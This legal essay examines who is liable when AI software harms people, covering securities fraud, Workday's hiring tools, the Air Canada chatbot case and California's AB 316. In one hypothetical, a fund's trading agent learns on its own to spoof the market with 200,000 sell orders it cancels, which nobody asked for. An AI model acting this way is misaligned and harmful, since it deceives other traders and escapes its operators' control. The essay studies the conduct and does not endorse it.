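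Eight years later, the Court made it easier to hold people liable for knowingly passing on a falsehood. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, e-mailed prospective investors that a client company had $10 million in confirmed assets, though he knew it had recently reported less than $400,000. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Lorenzo v. SEC* reports that he signed the e-mails but testified that he had sent them at his supervisor's direction. The SEC fined him $15,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The D.C. Circuit found that he was not the maker of the statements under *Janus*, because his supervisor had ultimate authority over them.

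The Supreme Court held him liable anyway. According to Willamette Law Online's *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), a person who spreads false statements with intent to defraud can violate paragraphs (a) and (c) without having made the statements. Justice Breyer wrote for the six-to-two majority this time. Justice Thomas, who had written *Janus*, objected that the decision left *Janus* with little effect. The ruling depends on what Lorenzo knew, so it applies to a false statement generated by software only if a human being recognised the falsehood and passed it on.

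### A revenue figure that nobody wrote

A listed manufacturer of kitchen equipment has an AI agent that answers investors' questions and updates the company's investor page. One morning the agent posts quarterly revenue of $540 million, when the real figure is $450 million. No employee wrote or read the post. The shares rise from $20 to $23, and an investor buys 1,000 of them at the higher price. That afternoon the company corrects the figure, the price drops back to $20, and the investor is down $3,000.

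The company is almost certainly the maker of the statement. The rule covers only persons, which undercuts any argument that the agent had ultimate authority because it chose the content and timing. Under *Janus*, the maker is whoever had that authority, whether or not they used it with any care. The trust in that case was the maker of prospectuses that its managers had helped to write, even though its board may have known nothing of the falsehood. Here the post appeared on the company's own page, and the company could have restricted the agent or switched it off.

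The same reasoning protects the agent's developer, which is in the position of the speechwriter. The SEC can pursue someone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violation, but the statute requires "another person" to have committed it, so the developer cannot be liable for assisting the company if the company did not commit fraud.

The investor's main difficulty is proving scienter, which the Supreme Court defined in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. The company's software has no mental state that the law recognises. The company's chief financial officer knew that revenue was $450 million but did not know about the post. The investor would like to combine the officer's knowledge with the software's post, as the judges in *Bockhorst* combined what State Farm's claims staff knew with what its computer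 sent out.

Federal appeals courts disagree about how far a plaintiff in a fraud case can pool the knowledge of a company's employees. The Fifth Circuit refused to do so in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004). It looked for an official who made, ordered or approved the statement, or supplied information for it, and who had the guilty state of mind. The investor loses under that test because the finance clerk who gave the agent access to the accounts supplied accurate information, and nobody approved the post.

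The Seventh Circuit was more generous to plaintiffs in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that a court could infer the company's scienter without identifying who lied, because officials who knew the truth must have approved so dramatic an announcement. That inference was sound in 2008, but it is much weaker for a company whose software publishes statements without human approval. Such a company can defeat it by proving that nobody reviewed the statement.

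The investor's best chance is under the Sixth Circuit's decision in *In re Omnicare* (2014), which also counts the state of mind of senior managers who ratify, recklessly disregard or tolerate a false statement after its release. If the chief financial officer saw the post at eleven and left it up until two because it was lifting the share price, her state of mind could count against the company. The majority in *Quoine* similarly included the later period, when somebody might discover a mistake and leave a program running to profit from it. A manager who knowingly e-mailed the false figure to analysts would be in much the same position as Lorenzo.

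A plaintiff could also argue that the company was reckless. A company that had already corrected two invented figures from the same agent, and still let it publish without a check, took an obvious risk with its investors' money. The claim would then rest on the decision to keep using the agent, which human beings made and can testify about. A first error by a well-tested agent looks like negligence at most.

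Proving any of this is hard for a private investor. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must contain facts that support a strong inference of scienter, and that inference must be at least as compelling as an innocent explanation. A software error is a fairly compelling innocent explanation. The Act also generally stops plaintiffs from demanding documents while the judge considers whether to dismiss the case, so the investor usually cannot get the company's records showing that managers had seen earlier errors until the complaint has survived.

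Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, think that courts can address an AI system's lack of a mind by treating legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. They point out that courts already convict corporations, which have no minds either. They would attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it, and they develop factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional. This is a reasonable proposal for a legislature, but it goes too far as a reading of current securities law, because a court that finds scienter in a corporation still normally relies on what some human being in it knew or must have known.

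### Why control-person liability may not help

Section 20(a) of the Exchange Act seems designed for this problem. It extends liability to "[e]very person who, directly or indirectly, controls any person liable" under the Act, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. A plaintiff does not have to show that the controller made the statement. If a human press officer had knowingly posted the false revenue figure, the investor could sue the company as the officer's controller, and the company would need to defend its own good faith.

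If an AI agent replaces the press officer, the claim fails because section 20(a) requires control of "any person liable". The company controls the agent more completely than it could control any employee, but the agent is not a person and cannot be liable. The investor could instead sue the chief executive for controlling the company, but that works only if the company is itself liable, and the lack of scienter again prevents that. Justice Breyer made the same point in *Janus* with his example of an innocent board. Liability under section 20(a) depends on someone else being liable, and in his example no one else was.

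Section 20(b) forbids doing "through or by means of any other person" what would be unlawful to do directly. The majority in *Janus* left open whether the section covers people who act through innocent intermediaries. The section does not fit software, which is not an "other person", but this matters less because someone who deliberately programs an agent to make false statements has lied using a tool, and Rule 10b-5 applies to them directly.

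Where the figure appears can matter more than any of these arguments. If it is in the registration statement for a sale of new shares, buyers of those shares can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving state of mind. If the company uses it to sell securities, the SEC can bring a case for negligence, as the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980). If it is in a quarterly report, it would breach the reporting rules, which do not require scienter, and two officers would have certified the report. If it is on an investor page and no share sale is under way, the investor who lost $3,000 can sue only under Rule 10b-5.

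### Orders that nobody planned to cancel

An AI agent can also mislead the market without saying anything. Suppose a fund tells its trading agent to buy 10,000 shares as cheaply as it can. The price is $20. The agent has learned from experience that large sell orders make other traders nervous, so it offers 200,000 shares for sale, waits for the price to slip to $19.95, buys its 10,000 and cancels the sell orders, saving the fund $500. Nobody at the fund asked for the sell orders or knows about them.

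Traders call this spoofing. In the stock market, prosecutors and the SEC would treat it as manipulation under Rule 10b-5 or section 9(a)(2) of the Exchange Act. Rule 10b-5 requires scienter. Section 9(a)(2) forbids trading that creates a false impression of activity or moves the price "for the purpose of" inducing others to buy or sell. In futures markets, the Commodity Exchange Act has since 2010 defined spoofing as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough for spoofing, but it can still use its broader anti-fraud rule against reckless manipulation.

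Automating a trading pattern is no defence for the trader who designed it. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the 2010 spoofing provision, used two programs that placed and cancelled orders within fractions of a second. The programmer who wrote them testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". On one exchange, Coscia's small orders were filled about 36 per cent of the time and his large orders 0.08 per cent of the time. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction in 2017.

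Neither kind of evidence transfers well to the fund's agent. No programmer can describe instructions to cancel orders, because the agent was only told to buy cheaply. The cancelled orders would still form a lopsided pattern. Jurors could infer from Coscia's pattern that he had planned it, because a hand-written program does what its designer wants, but a pattern that a model found for itself is much weaker evidence of anybody's plan. A warning could change the fund's position. If the fund's broker or the exchange writes to complain about the cancelled orders, the manager then knows what the agent does, and every further day of leaving it running looks deliberate.

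Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, made a similar distinction in a speech at Yale in February 2024. He separated harm that someone programs an AI model to cause, harm that was predictable when someone deployed it, and harm that nobody could have predicted. He had little doubt about liability for the first, thought the second depended on whether somebody had recklessly or knowingly disregarded the risk, and expected courts to work out some of the third. Harm from the fund's agent probably belongs in the second group by now, because an agent rewarded for buying cheaply in a market full of nervous traders has an obvious reason to discover spoofing.

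### Duties that do not depend on intent

Rules about supervision are easier for regulators to enforce. The SEC's Market Access Rule of 2010 applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. These brokers must have controls that block orders above set credit limits and orders that look like errors, and procedures reasonably designed to ensure compliance with the trading rules. The chief executive must certify these controls and procedures every year. A broker with poor controls breaks the rule regardless of anyone's intent.

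The SEC first enforced the Market Access Rule against Knight Capital, a large trading firm. On August 1, 2012, a technician's incomplete update left old code active on one of Knight's servers. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the firm's system sent more than four million orders into the market in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, and in 2013 it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. Nobody had wanted the trades, but the SEC did not have to prove intent. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error. In a fraud case, the parties might have argued about whether the firm "knew" what the e-mails said. Under the Market Access Rule, it was enough that Knight had no adequate system for acting on them.

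The fund with the spoofing agent is not a broker, so the rule does not apply to it directly, but its broker may have to explain why nobody noticed orders for 200,000 shares being placed and cancelled. Even a successful SEC case would not automatically compensate the traders who sold at $19.95. To recover their five cents a share, they would need their own claim, and the obvious ones, under Rule 10b-5 and section 9, raise the question of intent again.

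The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that oversees American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Its Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise each "associated person", a term built around human beings who work for the firm or control it, so an AI agent does not qualify. But the definition matters less than it seems to, because the rule also requires written procedures for the types of business in which the firm engages, so a firm that trades through an agent still needs procedures for that trading.

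Under another FINRA rule, in force since 2017, anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares must pass an exam and register as a securities trader. Like the rules that require a human signer, this links a particular human to the system, and it has a similar weakness. If an agent changes its own strategy, the registered person may be responsible for a modification they didn't know about until the exchange told them.

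### Who gives the advice

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates any "person" who gives investment advice for pay. In February 2017, SEC staff issued guidance on online services that build portfolios with algorithms. The guidance used "robo-adviser" to mean a registered firm that advises clients through an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. The firm therefore owes the same fiduciary duties as any other adviser. It has to explain how the algorithm works and what its limits are, ask clients enough to give suitable advice, and test the code.

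This reading leaves very little uncovered, because the Advisers Act has an anti-fraud provision that does not require intent. In 2023 the robo-adviser Betterment agreed to pay $9 million over a service that was supposed to reduce clients' taxes by selling investments at a loss. Among other failings, a coding error had stopped the software from doing so for some clients, though the SEC did not allege that anyone had caused the error deliberately. The SEC calculated that more than 25,000 accounts had missed about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

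In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have gone further, requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict of interest that arose when they used predictive technology to deal with investors. If an app's model learned that flashing confetti made customers trade more, and the firm earned money on each trade, the firm would have had to fix this even if no employee knew what the model had learned. The rule would have dealt well with learned behaviour, but it would also have covered much else. Critics thought its definition of "covered technology" was broad enough to include ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal on June 12, 2025, along with thirteen others from the previous administration, and left its 2017 guidance in place.

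### What the agencies have said about AI agents

The SEC has mostly relied on existing duties since then. In November 2025, its examiners said they would check whether firms' claims about their AI were accurate and whether firms had adequate procedures for supervising it, including in trading.

FINRA has been more specific about AI agents, which its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) included for the first time. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA defined them as systems that perform tasks autonomously "on behalf of a user" and warned that they might exceed the user's "actual or intended scope or authority". This is the language of agency law, but AI systems cannot be legal agents. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took the report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing when firms use generative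 AI.

In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert wrote that an agent is "someone" with authority to act for a person or organisation, but that with AI agents "we're clearly not referring to people". He listed agents that execute trades among the types firms were beginning to explore. The post created no new requirements and reminded firms that FINRA's rules are meant to be technology neutral. That approach is workable for supervision duties but less helpful for a rule about intent, which can be very hard to enforce against a firm that has handed its decisions to a model.

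By December 2026, a quarter of FINRA's member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that FINRA's latest suggestions include keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, recording their actions in detail, and deciding clearly who can shut them down. A brokerage that followed the first suggestion could not have an agent that spoofs. But these are only suggestions, and a firm whose competitors trade through agents has a strong reason to treat them as optional.

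The CFTC is at an earlier stage. In May 2026, its chair, Michael Selig, raised the possibility of AI rules for exchanges and other regulated businesses (Corso, 2026, *CFTC's Selig Says AI Regulations May Be On The Horizon*). The agency then held a public forum on October 28. Its agenda included whether and how the CFTC's framework might apply when autonomous agents trade for market participants (EconoTimes, 2026, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*). At the forum, Selig promised a "grounded" approach and invited suggestions from the industry, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

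Attributing the cancelled orders to the fund should be easier than finding intent. The fund is a person under the Commodity Exchange Act, and the CFTC has even persuaded a court to treat Ooki DAO, a loose group of token holders, as one. The Act also treats what an "official, agent, or other person" does for a company within the scope of their employment as the company's own act. Software is none of those, but a court would probably reach the same result by treating the AI agent as the fund's tool. Congress could remove the doubt by adding automated systems to the list. The orders would then clearly be the fund's, but a prosecutor would still have to find someone who had meant to cancel them.

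## Mobley v. Workday and the software vendor as an employer's "agent"

Job applicants in the United States can sue over a hiring practice that screens out a protected group at a higher rate, regardless of intent. This is called a disparate impact claim. A securities fraud claim, by contrast, can fail because nobody meant to deceive. But the federal statutes that allow disparate impact claims bind only certain kinds of defendant, mainly employers, and many employers now leave the first round of hiring to software they rent from another company.

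Derek Mobley sued Workday, which rents human resources software to employers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Mobley is an African American man over forty who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants through Workday, and that all of them turned him down. One job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another, at Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

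Mobley alleges that Workday's tools were trained on biased data and that its personality tests put people with anxiety or depression at a disadvantage. Software could infer his race and age from his CV, which lists his college and his graduation year, 1995. No court has decided whether the tools discriminated against him.

Mobley relies on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex among other things, and on separate statutes about age and disability. All three bind an "employer" and an "employment agency". Title VII defines "employer" as a person in an industry affecting commerce who has at least fifteen employees, and "any agent" of such a person. Workday would not have employed Mobley itself, so he had to argue that it fit one of these terms.

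### Finding workers and rejecting them

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), this was partly because Mobley had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture. He tried again, arguing that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer", meaning a business that controls access to jobs at another employer.

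The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these statutes, supported all three of Mobley's theories but did not endorse his factual claims. Its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) traces the indirect employer theory to a 1973 decision about a hospital that blocked a male nurse from working for female patients who wanted to hire him. Judge Lin did not rule on that theory.

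Judge Lin rejected the employment agency theory in July 2024. The statutes define an employment agency as a person who regularly undertakes "to procure employees for an employer". The EEOC argued that screening and referring candidates is a way of procuring them, and cited a county personnel board that had counted as an agency because it tested applicants and listed the suitable ones. She read "procure" as "find", and Mobley had found the vacancies himself on sites such as LinkedIn, coming across Workday only when he clicked to apply.

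### The delegated-function test

Mobley won on the argument that Workday could be an employer's "agent". Judge Lin held that a third party can be liable as an employer if an employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it. She took this test from *Williams v. City of Montgomery*, a 1984 Eleventh Circuit decision. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are plainly such functions. Mobley had also alleged that Workday did more than apply its customers' criteria by rote. Workday offered on its website to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and the rejections in the middle of the night suggested that no human had made them.

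At the hearing, Workday argued that Congress put "agent" in the definition only to make employers answer for their agents, not to make the agents themselves liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to hold individual supervisors liable. Judge Lin ruled that Workday raised this argument too late, but she answered it anyway. She explained that the Ninth Circuit wanted to protect people with limited resources and thought employers could be trusted to control their own staff. Workday is not an individual with limited resources, and nobody had alleged that its customers kept its tools under tight control.

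That answer fits poorly with ordinary agency law, which defines an agent partly by the principal's control. Judge Lin treated the customers' lack of tight control as a reason to keep Workday in the case. She followed other courts that had interpreted the same statutes by function, and the EEOC noted that California's Supreme Court had read those decisions the same way in 2023. But hers is only one trial judge's ruling, and an appeals court that gave "agent" its common-law meaning might require much more evidence of control.

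Workday also objected that it had only sold a tool, arguing that someone who calculates their taxes in Excel does not make Microsoft their tax preparer. The EEOC replied that Excel makes no decisions about taxes, whereas Mobley alleged that Workday's system decided whom to reject. The EEOC added that since 1985 the tax authorities have treated a firm selling computerised tax returns as a preparer if its program goes beyond "mere mechanical assistance".

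Judge Lin similarly distinguished software that takes part in deciding whom to hire from software that does not. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. Neither is an e-mail provider whose service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, did take part in hiring decisions.

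She also wrote that nothing in the statutes distinguishes between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one". She concluded that Workday, the company, could be its customers' agent, not that its software could be. Workday used the software to do the work, just as a benefits administrator in *Spirt*, a 1982 case she relied on, had used mortality tables to calculate lower pensions for women. The software has no legal duty to applicants and, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Operational Agency*, an AI system cannot be sued. The ruling was also provisional, since Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true.

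### A biased tool and an unsuspecting employer

Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that sells a screening tool it knows rejects everyone who went to a historically Black college, without its customers knowing. The lawyer accepted that an applicant could sue an employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew about this. Judge Lin concluded in her July 2024 order that if the vendor were not covered either, nobody in this scenario would be liable for intentional discrimination.

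Judge Lin reasoned that if software vendors could not count as agents, employers could hand hiring, firing and pay decisions to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse. The administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that paid women less, instead of calculating the payments itself. She thought Congress had already closed this responsibility gap by including "agent" in the definition of "employer".

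The argument is weaker for the claims that Mobley has left. Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. The surviving claims are about disparate impact, for which an applicant can sue an employer without showing that it knew of the effect. Employers could therefore still have been sued under Workday's reading, but Mobley would have had to sue them one by one, and one rejection by one employer shows no pattern, while a hundred rejections through the same software might. That is a good practical reason for letting applicants sue the vendor, but the statute's words "any agent" are a stronger legal basis.

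The federal government is now less likely to bring such cases itself, though private plaintiffs still can. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the guidance on hiring algorithms that the EEOC had cited in its brief later disappeared, and that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. In Connecticut, state law has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since October 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

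### From one applicant to 15,000

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged forty and over to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) limited the group to people whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. The employer also had to have seen the result, or the system had to have rejected the applicant automatically. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice from the applicants.

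Workday also denied that it recommends any applicants. Judge Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In her view, Mobley's theory covered any participation in the decision, even if the software could not reject an applicant without the employer's involvement. A vendor could therefore be an agent even if a human made the final choice.

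Two rulings in 2026 left Judge Lin's reading of "agent" in place. On March 6 she held that the age statute protects job applicants as well as employees. Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to add applicants to the statute, according to HR Dive. HR Dive also reports that she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend. The lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. On June 22 Judge Lin allowed California claims to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

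More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed those classes and asked Judge Lin to break up the age group too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three features at issue, using different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters and managers choose whom to reject. It also argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them.

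Workday also attacks the evidence of harm. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Because most job applications end in rejection or silence, this similarity is weak evidence against harm. A more useful comparison would be how often older and younger applicants advanced with the features on and off, but that would require data on age.

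The argument about recruiters is harder to answer, because delegation depends on what each employer handed over. Two recruiters may use identical settings, but one who reads every CV and ignores the scores has delegated nothing, while one who opens only the applications marked "strong" has delegated most of the screening. Judge Lin could accept this and still think that Workday was sometimes an agent. Each applicant would then have to prove that Workday was an agent for each job they applied for, which few could afford. She is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

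### Where the test stops

A vendor does not become an employer's agent if its software applies only criteria the employer has chosen. Judge Lin confirmed in 2025 that Workday would then be in the same position as a company that makes spreadsheet software. If a warehouse company sets a filter to reject everyone who graduated before 1990, for example, applicants can sue the warehouse company but not the vendor.

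Tools that learn an employer's preferences fall in between. Mobley alleges that a Workday product can observe that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday says the product only connects customers to other companies' AI. In the case Mobley describes, the bias starts with the employer, but nobody entered it as a rule. Judge Lin left open how much of any disparity comes from employers' preferences. If a vendor's model inferred the preference itself, the vendor would struggle to argue that the software was applying the employer's criteria by rote.

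Whether a vendor is an employer's agent under Title VII also depends on the employer's size. A café with eight employees is too small to be an "employer" under the statute, so a vendor that screens its applicants is not an employer's agent, and a rejected applicant would need to sue under a different law. If the same tool rejected someone who applied to a hotel with 200 staff, that applicant could sue the hotel and perhaps the vendor under Title VII.

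Many employers will not buy a hiring product. The hotel's manager might instead paste 300 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for the best ten. Unlike a spreadsheet, the chatbot takes part in the choice, so on a literal reading of Judge Lin's test its developer could be an agent. But she also required delegation, and the manager has not obviously delegated hiring to a developer that sells an all-purpose assistant and does not know about the vacancy. Workday, by contrast, had advertised its AI's decision-making as a reason to buy, as Mobley stressed in arguments reported by Lexis Legal News. The chatbot's developer probably has the better case, which would leave applicants with a claim only against the hotel. A start-up that sold the same model as a CV screener would be much closer to Workday's position.

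The hotel could go further and tell its own AI agent to fill twenty housekeeping jobs by Friday. The AI agent opens an account with a screening service, sends it 600 applications and books interviews with the forty applicants who pass. Nobody at the hotel knows that the service exists. If the AI agent is the hotel's tool, as it would be under the electronic contracting statutes, then the hotel has delegated the screening and the service is the hotel's agent. The service could object that no human at the hotel asked it to act, but its business is screening out applicants, so it can hardly be surprised that it is doing an employer's job.

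Mukherjee and Chang warn that when one AI system deploys others, the chain hides the link between a person's general instruction and the harm. This matters less for a disparate impact claim, because the applicant need not show that anyone at the hotel foresaw the result. It matters a great deal if the AI agent picked the service because the service passes over Black applicants. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, and it is possible that neither the hotel nor the service intended to discriminate.

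## Moffatt v. Air Canada and the defence that the software acted on its own

Most people harmed by software can sue for negligence, which requires them to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care, but not that anyone intended the harm. Only a person can be negligent, however, so the claimant has to find a human being or a company that was careless. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, decided by a Canadian tribunal in 2024, the airline appeared to argue that its chatbot, rather than the company, was responsible for the chatbot's mistake.

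Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after the trip.

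Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly home (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars), then applied for the reduced fare and e-mailed the airline for months. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. The parties still could not agree on a refund.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case on written evidence. Moffatt had no lawyer and had not named a legal claim, so Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently gave inaccurate or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result.

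Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The "separate legal entity" wording is his description of the argument, although people often attribute it to the airline. Air Canada's actual argument would have failed even if a human representative had given the information, because employers are generally liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers at work.

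Rivers replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for all the information on the site, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. He awarded $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages appear to be $10 too low, because the two tickets add up to $1,640.36 and Rivers used $1,630.36.

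The decision carries little formal weight because courts do not have to follow it, in British Columbia or anywhere else. The tribunal hears certain claims of up to $5,000, according to the law firm AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares it to Ontario's Small Claims Court. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on contract terms it did not produce and giving no information about what kind of chatbot it was using.

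Rivers is persuasive on the chatbot's status, but his finding of negligence has less support. He had no evidence about how Air Canada had chosen or tested the chatbot, and he inferred carelessness largely because the chatbot contradicted the web page. That inference was fair because the airline had offered no explanation, but it is little help in a case where the company can prove that it was careful.

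Treating the chatbot as a legal entity would not have got Moffatt a refund unless the chatbot had money and someone legally responsible for it. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that nonhuman legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to Hindu idols and rivers, have always operated through human officeholders who can be legally questioned and replaced. Courts in Idaho and Utah cannot treat a chatbot as a legal person because, as Mukherjee and Chang note, both states have passed laws against granting AI personhood.

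### The caretaker and the program

If a call-centre employee had carelessly given Moffatt the same wrong answer, Air Canada would have been vicariously liable, even if it had hired, trained and supervised that employee faultlessly. But vicarious liability requires that an employee (or, in some cases, another kind of legal agent) have committed a tort.

A chatbot is not a person anyone can employ, and it cannot commit a tort. The claimant therefore has to prove that the company using the software (the deployer) or its developer was itself careless, or that the software was a defective product. American product liability would not have helped Moffatt because, as *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains, it does not cover purely financial loss.

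For most claimants this change makes no difference, because they can prove that somebody was careless. It matters when everybody took reasonable care. Suppose a supermarket near Lake Tahoe, in California, uses an AI agent to decide each evening whether to send a truck to salt the car park. The developer tested the agent on records of 1,000 icy nights, and it failed to order salt on two of them. Human caretakers had missed nine, and a fixed rule based on temperature would have missed six. The developer told its customers about the two misses. The supermarket set the agent up as instructed, and a manager reviewed its decisions every week and found nothing wrong.

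One January evening, the forecast is for rain followed by a hard frost. The agent reads the forecast correctly but orders nothing, and nobody can work out why. At six the next morning, the first customer slips, breaks her wrist and gets an $8,000 hospital bill.

A caretaker who read that forecast and went home would almost certainly have been negligent, and the supermarket would owe the customer her $8,000. Because an agent made the decision instead, she has to show that the supermarket was unreasonable in choosing or supervising it. Her lawyer will look for a simple precaution that everybody overlooked, such as texting the manager whenever the agent leaves the car park unsalted on a freezing night. That could easily win the case. But around Lake Tahoe it freezes on most winter nights, often without rain, so suppose the judge accepts that managers would soon have stopped reading the messages.

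A negligence claim against the developer fails for similar reasons, which leaves product liability. Courts have often treated software as information or a service rather than a product. But Herbosch expects them to accept AI agents as products, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed.

Even then, the customer has trouble proving a defect. American law does not require proof of carelessness for a manufacturing defect, such as a crack in one bottle, but the item must depart from its intended design, and the supermarket's copy of the agent is the same as every other copy. For a design defect, she generally has to identify a reasonable alternative design, and the known alternatives miss more icy nights. The developer told the supermarket that the agent sometimes failed, so she cannot claim a lack of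 warnings either, and she pays the $8,000 herself.

This is a responsibility gap, but it is awkward to object to because fewer people fall in the car park with the agent in charge than when a caretaker was. Those who still fall have lost the claim they would have had against a careless caretaker's employer.

### What AB 316 takes away

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, became law on October 13, 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. In civil cases where AI allegedly harmed the plaintiff, the law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

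The bill the California Legislature first considered, in January 2025, covered only defendants who had developed or used the AI. The word "modified", added later, extends coverage to companies that adapt somebody else's model. A shop that only resells an AI product is not obviously covered. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published on Public.Law, also defines AI as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". That definition fits a learned model better than a hand-written program such as the one B2C2 used to trade ether, but the owner of a hand-written program would struggle to claim that it acted on its own anyway.

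The original bill did not specify which defences would survive. The final text lets a defendant present "[a]ny other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability". The drafting is slightly odd, because a plaintiff in a negligence case normally has to prove causation and foreseeability before the defendant needs any defence. The evident purpose is to let defendants keep contesting both.

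Defendants can also present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility in percentages, so the supermarket and the developer could each blame the other. Neither could ask the jury to assign, say, 30 per cent to the agent unless a court decided that software is an "entity". In that case, nobody would pay the agent's 30 per cent of the damages for pain and suffering, because defendants in California generally pay only their own share of those damages.

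AB 316 removes a defence but does not create any liability. The supermarket may not tell the jury that the agent decided by itself to leave the car park unsalted. It may still describe the developer's tests and its own weekly reviews, and argue that a reasonable company would have done no more. The claim of the customer with the broken wrist depends on California's existing rule, which AB 316 does not change, that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

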